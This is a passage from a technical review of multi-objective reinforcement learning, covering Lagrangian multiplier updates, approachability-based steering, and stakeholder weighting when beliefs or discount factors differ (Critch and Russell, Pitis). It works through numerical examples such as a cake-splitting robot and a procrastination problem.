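where η is a step size. The weight rises when the agent falls short of a requirement and falls when the agent exceeds it.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain et al., 2021) shows that finding the right multipliers may not be enough. In its example, an agent moves between a central region and two outer regions. From the centre it must go to an outer region, where it can stay or return to the centre. It must spend at least a third of its time in each outer region and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability is optimal, and the agent then spends a third of its time in each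 region.

Time in the centre has a weight of 1, and time in the outer regions is weighted by the multipliers λ₁ and λ₂. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy returns to the centre whenever it can and spends half its time there. If one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the best policy stays in that outer region forever. All of these policies break a requirement. The optimal multipliers both equal 1, but every policy then gets the same score, so the scores can't be used to choose a policy.

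Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect this problem to be widespread. For any fixed weights, some deterministic policy is optimal, but constrained problems often require a stochastic one. When they do, several policies must tie under the optimal weights.

Their solution is to keep updating the multipliers while the agent is in use:

1. During training, the agent learns a policy that takes both the state and the multipliers as inputs, much like the weight-conditioned policies described earlier. It trains on many multiplier values, which stay fixed while it learns to act under them.
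2. In use, the agent starts with all multipliers at zero and acts for a set number of steps.
3. It updates the multipliers, switches to the policy for the new values, and repeats.

They prove that the agent's long-run averages then meet every requirement with probability one, and that its main reward comes close to the optimum if η is small. The proof assumes bounded rewards, unbiased estimates of the averages, and at least one policy that satisfies every requirement by a margin. The guarantee covers the whole sequence of actions. If the designer stops the updates, the agent may be left with a policy that stays in one region forever.

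The multipliers work as a memory because each one, while it stays above zero, is proportional to the agent's total shortfall on the corresponding requirement. They carry a shortfall forward for as long as the agent operates. An ESR agent also adds a record of past rewards to its state, but it starts a new record with each run.

The experiments also show why it helps to learn the policies in advance. A standard primal-dual method, which adjusts the policy and the multipliers together, has to relearn its behaviour after each switch. In the three-region example, one multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 updates, but the policy changed only after about 390,000, and the shortfall kept growing in between. When the policy took the multipliers as an input, it changed at the same update as the multiplier.

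In a larger test, an agent moved around a square area and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. But the requirements took up only half of the agent's time and there was no main reward to maximize, so the test provides little evidence of how close the method comes to the optimum.

One multiplier per requirement can only control an average. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a limit on the total cost of a run does not make every state safe. Constraining each state separately requires a multiplier for each state, so the weights have to depend on the state as well as on past shortfalls.

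### Steering the average toward a target

Mannor and Shimkin let the designer specify a target set containing all acceptable average reward vectors. Their first example is a heater and a cooler that can't hold the temperature steady at an acceptable level. To keep the long-run average in range, the controller turns on the cooler when the average so far is too high and the heater when it is too low.

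With several objectives, the agent steers as follows:

1. Each time the system returns to a chosen reference state, the agent calculates its average reward vector so far.
2. If the average is in the target set, it can act as it likes until the next return.
3. Otherwise, it finds the nearest point in the target set and the unit vector u that points there from the current average.
4. Until the next return, it maximizes the single reward u·r.

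The entries of u are the weights. If a greenhouse has been on average 3 units too warm and 4 units too dry, u is (−0.6, 0.8), so the agent tries to lower the temperature and raise the humidity. In the three-action example, suppose the target is an average of at least 4.5 for each objective. After one Left run, the average is (9,1) and the nearest acceptable point is (9,4.5), so u is (0,1). The first objective gets no weight because it already meets its target. Under the sum of logarithms, its marginal weight would be 1/9.

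The method builds on Blackwell's 1956 approachability theorem, which uses a line through the nearest acceptable point, at right angles to u. The agent can steer its average into the target set if, from every point outside the set, it has a policy whose expected reward lies on or beyond this line, whatever other agents do. For convex target sets, this condition is also necessary. *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* (2025) gives the optimal rate for Blackwell's original setting of repeated games. After T rounds, the distance to the target is at most proportional to 1/√T, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds.

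Steering is most useful when other agents behave unpredictably. Mannor and Shimkin note that without such agents, a fixed policy, possibly randomized, can reach any target set that is reachable at all. With an adversary, the agent may have to react to its running average.

A learning agent can't solve a new problem for every possible direction, so Mannor and Shimkin use a finite set of directions and train a learner for each. The number of directions needed for a given precision can grow exponentially with the number of objectives, but nine were enough for two objectives. In a simulated greenhouse where an adversary tried to push the average away from the target set, the average moved to the set in all three sample runs of 100,000 steps and then stayed mostly near its edge.

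Their second test resembles the firm's problem. Messages join a queue with nine places, and the agent chooses how fast to serve them. It tries to keep the queue short while keeping its average service rate at or below 0.75. Since the agent doesn't know in advance how short the queue can be, it also estimates the best result it can achieve within the limit. In one run, this estimate settled at the equivalent of about one waiting message on average.

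*An Online Multiobjective Policy Gradient for Long-run Average-reward Markov Decision Process* (2025) combines steering with policy gradients. Its algorithm recalculates the weights from the running average but updates a single policy instead of using a separate learner for each direction.

### When transitions are random

Many multi-objective algorithms extend Q-learning by estimating a value vector for each action and choosing the action whose vector has the highest utility. This can fail under SER if chance affects which states the agent reaches. In *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024), Ding, Vamplew and colleagues studied this problem in a small game called Space Traders.

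A ship travels from planet A to planet B and back. On each leg, the agent chooses a slow indirect route that always succeeds, a direct route that succeeds 90% of the time, or a teleporter that takes no time and succeeds 85% of the time. The whole trip must succeed at least 88% of the time, and should otherwise take as little time as possible. The table shows five of the nine deterministic policies.

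| Outward leg | Return leg | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 100% | 22 |
| Indirect | Direct | 90% | 19.9 |
| Direct | Indirect | 90% | 14.5 |
| Direct | Direct | 81% | 12.61 |
| Teleport | Indirect | 85% | 8.5 |

The best deterministic policy takes the direct route out and the indirect route back. But an agent at planet B chooses the direct route back, because it is faster and its 90% chance of success is above the threshold. The outward leg then has to be indirect, so the trip takes 19.9 units of time instead of 14.5. At planet B, the agent ignores the runs in which the ship never got there, although they count toward the success rate. Adding accumulated rewards to the state doesn't help, because every ship that reaches planet B has accumulated a success reward of zero.

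Ding and colleagues tested standard multi-objective Q-learning and three possible remedies. Each method had 20 trials of 20,000 runs. The table shows how many trials ended with the best deterministic policy.

| Method | Constant learning rate | Learning rate reduced to zero | Modified game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 1 | 0 | not tested |
| Penalty for losing the ship | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Statistics about other runs | 15 | 20 | 0 |
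| Choice among whole policies | 14 | 20 | not tested |

The last column shows that two of the remedies depended on details of the game. The penalty gave the agent at planet B information about how risky the outward leg had been, but it stopped working when an extra stop on the direct route delayed the loss of the ship. The third method estimates how often the agent reaches each state and what it earns in runs that don't go there. Its estimates included exploratory runs, and it kept choosing the same policy after the experimenters changed the travel times so that a different one was best.

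Choosing a whole policy before departure avoids the problem at planet B, but the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With three actions in each of 20 states, there are about 3.5 billion policies.

The first two columns show that noisy estimates are another problem. A few lucky trips can raise a policy's estimated success rate above 88%, and the agent then switches to a policy that breaks the requirement. Reducing the learning rate made the agents consistent, but the standard method then chose the wrong policy in all 20 trials.

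Policies that randomize can do better still under SER. Suppose the agent always returns by the indirect route, but on the way out it teleports with probability 0.8 and takes the indirect route with probability 0.2. The success rate is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 100% = 88%, and the average time is 0.8 × 8.5 + 0.2 × 22 = 11.2. No deterministic policy that meets the requirement averages less than 14.5.

With a Lagrange multiplier of 90 units of time per successful trip, both parts of this mixture score 68, while the best deterministic policy scores only 66.5. Ding and colleagues suggest policy gradient methods, which evaluate the policy as a whole, but caution that most produce stochastic policies, which are unacceptable in some applications.

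### Utility at both levels

A designer may care about individual runs and about the average. *AETDICE*, from June 2026, covers both with the objective

G(E[F(R)]),

where R is the return vector of one run. The function F turns it into one or more utilities, and G combines their averages into a single score. If F leaves the returns unchanged and G is a concave utility function, the objective is SER. If F is nonlinear and G simply adds up the averages, it is ESR. The new case is the one in which both are nonlinear.

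Kim and colleagues define a family of objectives that runs from ESR at α = 0 to SER at α = 1. At α = ½, F and G both apply 2(√x − 1) to each objective, and G then adds the results. In the three-action example, F gives (4,0) for Left, (2,2) for Middle and (0,4) for Right, so an even mixture of Left and Right averages (2,2), the same as Middle. Below α = ½ the agent should choose Middle, as under ESR, and above it the mixture is better, as under SER.

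The algorithm learns from a fixed dataset of recorded runs:

1. It adds the accumulated rewards and the step number to each recorded state. It replaces each reward with the resulting change in F, as in the ESR method described earlier.
2. It learns a weight μ_i for each utility, together with a network ν that plays the role of a value function. For each recorded step, it calculates an advantage e = μ·(change in F) + ν(next state) − ν(current state).
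3. It converts the advantage into a ratio, max(0, 1 + e/β), which estimates how much more often the best policy would take this step than the dataset does.
4. It trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, with each action weighted by its ratio.

The number β sets the penalty for departing from the dataset. At the solution, the weights μ equal the slopes of G at the average utilities, so the algorithm learns the marginal weights along with the policy.

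The penalty also breaks the tie that fixed weights leave. Suppose a dataset for the three-action example contains each action equally often, and the designer chooses SER with β = 0.25. At the solution, both weights are 1/5, and the ratios are 1.5 for Left, 0 for Middle and 1.5 for Right. The policy therefore chooses Left and Right with probability ½ each. Other mixtures of the two have the same weighted score but are further from the dataset.

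In the first test, a simulated taxi served two groups of passengers. The ESR policy served both groups in each run, while the SER policy served one group in some runs and the other group in the rest. The table shows each policy's scores under three criteria, averaged over three random seeds.

| Policy trained for | ESR score | Score at α = ½ | SER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESR | 1.197 | −0.797 | 1.130 |
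| α = ½ | 0.193 | −0.788 | 1.748 |
| SER | 0.110 | −1.045 | 1.804 |

Each policy scored highest on the criterion it was trained for, but at α = ½ the ESR policy scored almost as high as the policy trained for that objective.

In a maze with three goals, the ESR policy, which balances every run, collected a total reward of 86.1 per run, compared with 213.8 for the SER policy. On the pure ESR objective, a standard offline algorithm trained on the changes in F scored slightly higher than AETDICE (7.20 against 6.79).

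The clearest benefit of combining the two levels came from a simulated four-legged robot that could move in two directions. Kim and colleagues chose an F that rewards specializing in one direction during a run, and a G that rewards balance between the average utilities. The trained robot moved in one direction in some runs and the other in the rest. It scored 13.69, compared with 13.05 for the best method that lacked one or both kinds of nonlinearity. The score is a sum of logarithms, so the product of the two average utilities was about 1.9 times as high. For a two-legged robot trained on expert data, the difference was within the variation between seeds (13.87 against 13.78).

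Another experiment rewarded the two-legged robot for distance travelled relative to effort. When distance had a low weight, the robot fell in 21.3% of runs, and adding a utility for staying upright reduced this to 1.7%. When distance had a higher weight, adding the utility reduced falls from 5.3% to 1.0% of runs but also lowered the efficiency score from 2.05 to 1.10. In both cases G was a sum, so the objective was ESR.

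The method's main limitation is how much data it needs. Every objective to which F applies a nonlinear function adds a dimension to the state, so the dataset has to cover the accumulated rewards as well as the original states. In a small grid world, 30 recorded runs covered only 24–32% of the augmented states that an agent could reach.

The algorithm can fill some of these gaps without new runs, because the accumulated rewards don't affect how the environment responds. A recorded step remains valid if the algorithm copies it with a different reward total. In the grid world, this raised coverage to 69–79% and closed, on average, another 9% of the gap between the policy that collected the data and the best possible one.

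## Stakeholders who differ in beliefs or in patience

Under ESR and SER, the weights change because the utility function is nonlinear. An agent that adds up its stakeholders' utilities may still have to change their weights over time if the stakeholders disagree about the facts or differ in patience. Without such differences, a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports fixed weights.

### Harsanyi's theorem

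The theorem is about an agent that has to rank plans on behalf of several stakeholders, who each have a ranking of their own. It rests on three assumptions:

- All the stakeholders rank plans by expected utility, and so does the agent. This requires independence, among other things: someone who prefers plan A to plan B must also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
- If every stakeholder is indifferent between two plans, so is the agent. Economists call this Pareto indifference.
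- Everyone uses the same probabilities.

It follows that the agent's value for a plan is a weighted sum of the stakeholders' values, plus a constant:

V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) restates the theorem for reinforcement learning and notes that the same weights apply to every state and policy.

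To see why, suppose one plan is worth (10,0) to two stakeholders and 6 to the agent, and another is worth (0,10) to them and 4 to the agent. By expected utility, a fair coin toss between the plans is worth (5,5) to the stakeholders and 5 to the agent. By Pareto indifference, any other plan worth (5,5) to the stakeholders must also be worth 5 to the agent. The agent's value therefore changes at a constant rate with each stakeholder's value, and these rates are the weights.

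The theorem doesn't determine the weights. They can even be negative, unless the agent is also required to prefer whatever all the stakeholders prefer. Pitis deliberately omits this requirement, which allows the agent to do the opposite of what a sociopath wants when everyone else is indifferent. Nash welfare and other welfare functions designed for fairness are not weighted sums, so an agent that uses one must violate one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

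### When stakeholders expect different things

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) drops the assumption that stakeholders assign the same probabilities. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half a cake and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each knows what the other believes, and neither wants to change their mind.

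If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. It could instead give the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Before they see the cake, both prefer this policy to an equal split.

No fixed weights can produce this policy. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r Bob's. Once the robot has seen the cake, giving it all to Alice scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r). Whatever the colour, Alice gets the whole cake if r is above 2/3, Bob gets it if r is below 1/3, and they share it if r is in between. At exactly 2/3, the robot could use the colour to break the tie between giving Alice everything and splitting the cake, but Bob would still never get more than half.

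The weights therefore have to depend on what the robot sees. Critch and Russell's theorem gives the exact rule, which follows in four steps:

1. The agent may randomize between policies at the start, so the achievable pairs of expected utilities form a shape without dents. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximizes w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some starting weights. Here E₁ is an average under Alice's beliefs, and E₂ is an average under Bob's.
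2. Each of these averages is a sum over the possible histories h of actions and observations up to a given step: E_j[U_j] = Σ_h P_j(h) E_j[U_j | h].
3. Once the agent has a particular history h, its next action can affect only the term for that history. It should therefore choose the action that maximizes w₁P₁(h)E₁[U₁ | h] + w₂P₂(h)E₂[U₂ | h].
4. P₁(h) and P₂(h) both include the probabilities with which the agent chose its own past actions. These are the same for both stakeholders, so they don't affect the comparison. What remains is the probability that each stakeholder gave to the observations, given those actions.

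Each new observation multiplies a stakeholder's weight by the probability that stakeholder had assigned to the observation. The agent also uses each stakeholder's own beliefs to estimate what an action is worth to them. If Alice and Bob share all their beliefs, each observation multiplies both weights by the same number, so the ratio between the weights never changes, which is equivalent to using Harsanyi's fixed weights.

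In the cake example, suppose the robot starts with equal weights and sees a red cake. Alice's weight becomes ½ × 0.9 and Bob's becomes ½ × 0.1. Alice then has 0.9 of the total weight, which is above the threshold of 2/3, so she gets the whole cake.

Both expect to gain influence under this rule. Alice thinks her share will be 0.9 with probability 0.9 and 0.1 otherwise, which averages 0.82. Bob calculates the same average for his own share. The two shares always add up to 1, so at least one stakeholder is too optimistic, but each has a reason to accept the policy in advance.

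The rule has the same form as Bayes' rule. The agent behaves as if a coin toss, weighted by w₁ and w₂, had decided both who is right about the world and whose utility the agent should serve. Each observation is evidence about how the coin landed. In an earlier version of the work, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) calls this coin a fiction because the way the world works doesn't determine whose interests matter. Critch adds that a person who acted on this mixture of outlooks might feel they were discovering the answers to moral questions by observing the world.

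### A test on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested the rule in a modified version of FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. The first stakeholder wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that the agent's moves always succeed. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that on each move the agent slips with probability 0.2 and lands on a neighbouring square other than the intended one.

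The best action depends on the agent's position and the current weights. There are infinitely many possible weights, so the team used point-based value iteration to calculate values at a sample of 331 points.

The agent first ran in a world where moves always succeed. It started towards goal 2, but after eight successful moves it turned and went to goal 1. Each success multiplied the first stakeholder's weight by 1 and the second's by 0.8. Eight successes therefore shifted the ratio between the weights by a factor of 1/0.8⁸, or about 6, in favour of the first stakeholder.

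In the slippery world, the first move failed. The first stakeholder had considered this impossible, so their weight fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2. The rule penalizes overconfident stakeholders heavily, because a weight of zero can never recover. If the first stakeholder had allowed even a 1% chance of slipping, their weight relative to the second's would have fallen by a factor of only 20 (0.2/0.01), and enough successful moves could have restored it.

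The team also estimated how much reward the losing stakeholder still expected at each stage of the actual path, by running 100 simulations from that stage in the world this stakeholder believed in. In the world without slipping, the second stakeholder's forecast stayed high until the agent turned towards goal 1, then dropped sharply. In the slippery world, the first stakeholder's forecast collapsed after one move. Once the forecast drops, the losing stakeholder has a reason to stop cooperating.

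This test has only two runs and mainly confirms that a program can follow the rule. In the reviews NIPS published with the paper (2018), one reviewer pointed out that the agent calculates its actions from models it already has, which is planning, not reinforcement learning. Two reviewers questioned whether people could state their beliefs precisely enough for the method. One of these two also doubted that people would accept a Pareto-optimal policy that treats them unfairly, since they often seem to prefer a fairer policy that is not Pareto-optimal.

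### Should the agent settle bets?

Critch and Russell describe the cake policy as a bet. If Alice's and Bob's utilities are comparable, an equal split gives a total of 40, while the bet gives one of them the whole cake and a total of only 30, whatever the colour turns out to be. Both prefer the bet only because each expects to win.

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015; written in 1997) argues that such agreement should carry no weight. In its example, the inhabitants of a poor country all want a bridge to their rich neighbour. Some hope that the goods and people it brings will end a way of life they consider backward. The others love that way of life and want the bridge because they think it will bring a little convenience and change nothing else. An international organization is willing to pay for the bridge if everyone agrees.

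Mongin argues that a bare preference gives an outside observer no reason to act. The observer has to rely on the reasons behind the preferences, and in the bridge case those reasons conflict. The unanimous vote therefore doesn't settle whether the organization should build the bridge. Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. The cake bet is another example, since Alice and Bob agree on a policy because they disagree about both the probable colour and who should get the cake.

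Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that separates bets from other agreements between people with different beliefs. To pass, a change must meet two conditions:

- Everyone whom it affects prefers it, given their own beliefs.
- There is some single belief under which all of them would still prefer it.

A bet on the price of oil fails the requirement that some shared belief could make both sides expect to gain. Ann thinks the price will probably be above $100 in a year and Bill thinks it probably won't, so each is happy to bet a dollar against the other. But under any shared belief, one person's expected gain is the other's expected loss.

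Two people can disagree about a start-up's odds and still make a deal that doesn't depend on their disagreement. Suppose Agnes thinks her idea has a 90% chance of earning $10 million but doesn't want to risk the $1 million it requires. Barry puts the chance at only 30%, but he is willing to provide the money for half of the profit, because by his estimate he would gain $0.8 million on average (0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1). Both would still want the deal if Barry shared Agnes's optimism.

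The cake policy fails the test because no shared belief about the cake's colour would make both Alice and Bob prefer the bet to an equal split. If q is the shared probability that the cake is red, Alice prefers the bet only if 30q > 20, that is, q > 2/3, and Bob prefers it only if 30(1 − q) > 20, that is, q < 1/3. If they both thought the colours equally likely, each would expect 15 from the bet and 20 from the split.

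Failing the test only removes the argument that the robot has to carry out the bet because Alice and Bob both want it. It doesn't make the split better than the bet, and the split can't dominate it, since both of them prefer the bet.

The shared belief in this test need not be one that anybody holds. Gilboa and colleagues reason that if each person could be wrong, all of them could be. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014) suggest in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* that everyone should instead have to prefer the change under each person's beliefs. The cake bet fails this condition too, because Bob would get only 3 by Alice's probabilities. Gilboa and Samuelson later argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that their original test may be too narrow for people who can't put exact probabilities on events.

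Pitis also objects that the bet is socially suboptimal if the agent knows more than the stakeholders. Suppose the robot has reliable information that nine in ten of the bakery's cakes are red. Under the colour policy, Alice will then get 27 on average and Bob only 3. If the robot told Bob this, he would no longer want the bet. Pitis concludes that designers should try to bring the stakeholders' beliefs together instead of building an agent that exploits the difference. The agent could instead use its own probabilities for everyone, which restores Harsanyi's fixed weights but may lead to policies that the stakeholders would reject.

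Critch and Russell can partly answer this, because their theorem covers only disagreements that survive discussion. It assumes that each stakeholder knows what the other believes and has chosen not to change their mind. Mongin gives an example that shows why this condition matters. Two people each privately draw a ball from an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, then put it back. Each tells an observer whether the total number of white balls they drew is more likely to be even or odd. Both answer "odd". Only someone who drew a white ball would say this, so the observer can infer that both drew white and the total is even. If the two had told each other their answers, they would have reached the same conclusion.

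A person gives this answer only if they drew a white ball, since they expect the other person's ball to be black. The observer can conclude that both balls were white, so the number of white balls is two, which is even. Both people are wrong, and they would correct themselves if they heard each other's answers. An agent that accepted their first answers would be working with beliefs that neither would keep. Critch acknowledges that real stakeholders often have private information, and suggests that Alice could give up some of her weight in exchange for Bob's information.

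The other reply is that the theorem is about what parties would agree to in a negotiation. Critch and Russell consider two parties, such as rival nations, that could build separate and competing AI systems if a shared one is not attractive enough. Each party judges the shared system by its own beliefs, so a system that does not take the bet offers both of them less than it could. Mongin asks instead what an impartial observer should endorse, and the only agreement the parties would sign can still rest on a mistaken belief.

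Pareto optimality is not enough even for negotiators, because an agent that serves Alice and ignores Bob is also Pareto-optimal. Any change that helps Bob would make Alice worse off. Critch lists several things a full theory of bargaining would have to add, including what each party could get without an agreement and how to make the parties report their beliefs honestly.

Mongin also describes an impossibility theorem about the Pareto principle. Suppose an observer has a single set of probabilities and a single utility function over outcomes, as ordinary Bayesian decision theory requires. If the stakeholders differ in both beliefs and utilities, the observer can respect all their unanimous preferences only by adopting one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. Critch and Russell's agent avoids this restriction because the utility it assigns to an outcome depends on what it has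 seen. It puts more value on Alice having the cake when the cake is red, although neither Alice nor Bob does.

### When stakeholders differ in patience

Stakeholders can differ in patience without any of them being mistaken. Gilboa and colleagues accept trades that rest on different tastes because tastes, unlike beliefs, can't be wrong. If patience is a taste, their objection to bets doesn't apply to trades that rest on different levels of patience. But differences in patience also rule out fixed weights, as Pitis shows with an example about procrastination.

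Each day, an agent either works or plays. A day of play earns 0.5 for the play objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work earns 0.3 for the work objective, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The two objectives could also represent two stakeholders. Following Harsanyi, the agent adds their values with equal weights.

| Plan | Value for play | Value for work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
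| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent will face the same choice, and if it again gives the objectives equal weights, it will again decide to play for one more day. If it does this every day, it plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

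A Markovian policy can't carry out the best plan, because the state is the same every day. To start working on the second day, the agent has to remember that it played on the first.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. To Harsanyi's assumptions he adds time-consistency, which requires that plans for tomorrow be ranked the same way today as they will be tomorrow. Values then satisfy a form of the Bellman equation, with discount factor γ for the agent and γ_i for each stakeholder i. Pitis also assumes that every stakeholder affects the agent's ranking, that the agent must be able to handle any combination of stakeholders, and that it has at least three plans, none of which is a mixture of the others. No way of combining the stakeholders' rankings satisfies all these conditions.

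The core of the proof is short. Take two plans that start with the same action, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences between the plans' values from the next step on, for stakeholders 1 and 2. The agent can work out how much better one plan is in two ways:

- It can discount each stakeholder's difference and then add them: w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂.
- It can add the differences and then apply its own discount factor: γ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂).

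Both must give the same result for every pair of plans. If stakeholder 2 is indifferent between the plans, Δ₂ is zero, so γ must equal γ₁. If stakeholder 1 is indifferent, γ must equal γ₂. γ can equal both only if the stakeholders have the same discount factor.

The repair is to let the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each weight by that stakeholder's own discount factor and divides it by the agent's:

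w_i ← w_i γ_i / γ

The two results are always equal when the second calculation uses the updated weights. The agent needs to add only one number per stakeholder to its state.

The theorem doesn't determine γ. The agent could use the highest of the stakeholders' discount factors, for example, or choose γ so that the weights always add up to 1. Pitis regards the choice as an ethical question and doesn't try to answer it. The choice doesn't affect how the agent ranks its plans at any given moment, because changing γ scales all the weights equally.

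In the procrastination example, the agent now gives less weight to play on the second day. The table leaves out the division by γ.

| Day | Weight on play | Weight on work | Score for playing | Score for working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.243 |

The agent plays on the first day and works from then on, as it planned. On the second day it prefers work by only 0.02 (0.27 against 0.25), which is also the difference between the totals of 3.20 and 3.18.

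Pitis names work by Weitzman (2001), Zuber (2011), and Chambers and Echenique (2018) as the closest results in economics. Those results deal with streams of consumption, while the new theorem covers decision processes with states and actions. For example, if one person discounts by 0.9 a day and another by 0.5, their combined weight is 2 today and 1.4, 1.06 and 0.854 on the next three days. The ratio of each weight to the one before rises from 0.70 to 0.76 to 0.81, so the group becomes more patient about later days. No single discount factor can reproduce that.

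### Two owners of a hotel

Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, extend this line of work by studying how hard it is to find the best plan. In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it once, at a cost of $1 million each in that year, and then earn $6 million each in every later year. Their rewards are always identical, but Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The values in the table are calculated from their formula and are in millions of dollars.

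| Years before expanding | Value to Alice | Value to Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice wants to expand at once and Bob never wants to, but the total is highest if they wait two years. Pitis's rule explains the timing. If they expand this year instead of next, Alice gains 0.67 and Bob loses 1.67, so the agent should expand once Alice's weight is more than 2.5 times Bob's. Her discount factor is twice his, so the ratio of their weights doubles every year, from 1 to 2 to 4, and passes 2.5 after two years.

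An agent without memory that doesn't randomize can only expand at once or never, and the total is then at most 13.50. If the agent instead expands with probability ¼ each year, the total averages 13.67, which is still less than 14.11.

Bahmani and colleagues prove that the best plan needs only the current state and a count of the steps so far. An algorithm can find it in polynomial time, as long as no two discount factors are extremely close together. Requiring the agent to be memoryless results in a worse plan that is also harder to find. Deciding whether a memoryless plan can reach a given total is NP-hard, even with two stakeholders whose rewards are identical, so there is probably no fast method for it.

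When stakeholders differ only in their constant discount factors, the weights depend only on time, so a step counter is enough to track them. Different beliefs make the weights depend on the observations so far. If stakeholders differ in both, stakeholder i's weight after t steps is the starting weight times γ_i^t times the probability that i gave to those observations.

Under the patience rule, everyone knows from the start that the most patient stakeholder will end up with almost all the weight. In the long run, Bahmani and colleagues' algorithm therefore chooses what is best for that stakeholder and uses the others' interests only to break ties. Impatient stakeholders can accept this because they care little about the distant future.

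These results assume that the agent maximizes a weighted sum of utilities. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) lists differences in patience and in attitudes to risk as an open problem for other welfare criteria, because the four criteria it considers treat all stakeholders alike.

### Whose priorities count later

The repaired agent is time-consistent, but its weights on the first day determine its weights on every later day. Economists call this a first-period dictatorship, and Pitis cites a 1978 result by Ferejohn and Page that time-consistency leads to it under mild additional assumptions. In the procrastination example, the ratio of the weight on work to the weight on play grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 each day and reaches about 357:1 after ten days. Someone who took over the agent then and cared equally about both objectives would find that it gave play very little weight.

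A single person might welcome such a commitment as a cure for procrastination. It is harder to defend if the agent serves successive generations, because the first generation's priorities bind all later ones. Adding future generations as stakeholders doesn't solve the problem. If infinitely many generations each have a positive weight, the weights must shrink towards zero for the total to stay finite, so some finite group of early generations holds nearly all the weight.

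One alternative is to ignore time and choose the single Markovian policy that gives the best average value over all days. In the example, this policy is to work forever, with a value of 3.00. But playing once first would raise the value to 3.20 for whoever decides on the first day and wouldn't hurt anyone who decides later. More generally, Pitis notes that no rule can always treat all generations equally and also accept every change that helps some of them and harms none.

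Another option is to reset the weights every N steps. Each decision maker then controls only a limited period, but the agent in the example would play again after every reset. Pitis prefers a gradual version called historical discounting:

y_i ← η y_i γ_i / γ + (1 − η) w_i

Here y_i is the weight the agent uses for objective i, and w_i is the weight the current decision maker would choose. The number η, between 0 and 1, controls how much influence past decision makers keep. If η is 1, this is the repaired rule, and the first day's decision maker determines everything. If η is 0, each day's decision maker sets the weights independently, and the agent procrastinates.

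Suppose η is 0.95 and the agent's own discount factor is 0.9. On the second day the weight on play is 0.58, so playing scores 0.29 and working scores 0.30, and the agent starts to work. The weight on play then falls towards about 0.11 instead of zero, because each new day's preference adds a little to it.

Pitis tests the rule on a version of the example in which the agent's priorities also change. Over the first ten steps, its interest shifts from ordinary play to occasional play, which earns a reward only after a long enough break and has a discount factor of 0.9. The table shows the start of the best plan for each η and the whole plan's value to the first day's decision maker. After this opening, every plan except the last settles into one step of play every ten steps.

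| η | Value on the first day | Opening of the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.30 | 2.635 | 5 steps of play |
| 0.50 | 2.932 | 3 steps of play |
| 0.90 | 3.105 | 1 step of play, 14 of work |
| 0.95 | 3.163 | 1 step of play, 23 of work |
| 0.98 | 3.198 | 1 step of play, 50 of work |
| 1 | 3.200 | 1 step of play, and only work after that |

When η drops from 1 to 0.98, the first decision maker loses only 0.002, because even the patient work objective discounts rewards 51 steps away to less than half a percent of their value. Later decision makers gain much more, since the agent eventually acts on their priorities. The change in priorities is complete at the tenth step, but the agent does not act on it until long afterward. With η at 0.90, this delay is much shorter, and the first decision maker loses about 3%.

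## Whether one fixed reward function can do the same work

All the methods so far assume that one fixed reward function is not enough. The opposing view is that a designer can express any goal as a single number that the agent receives at each step, and that if the right trade-off seems to change, the state description must be incomplete.

### The case for a single reward

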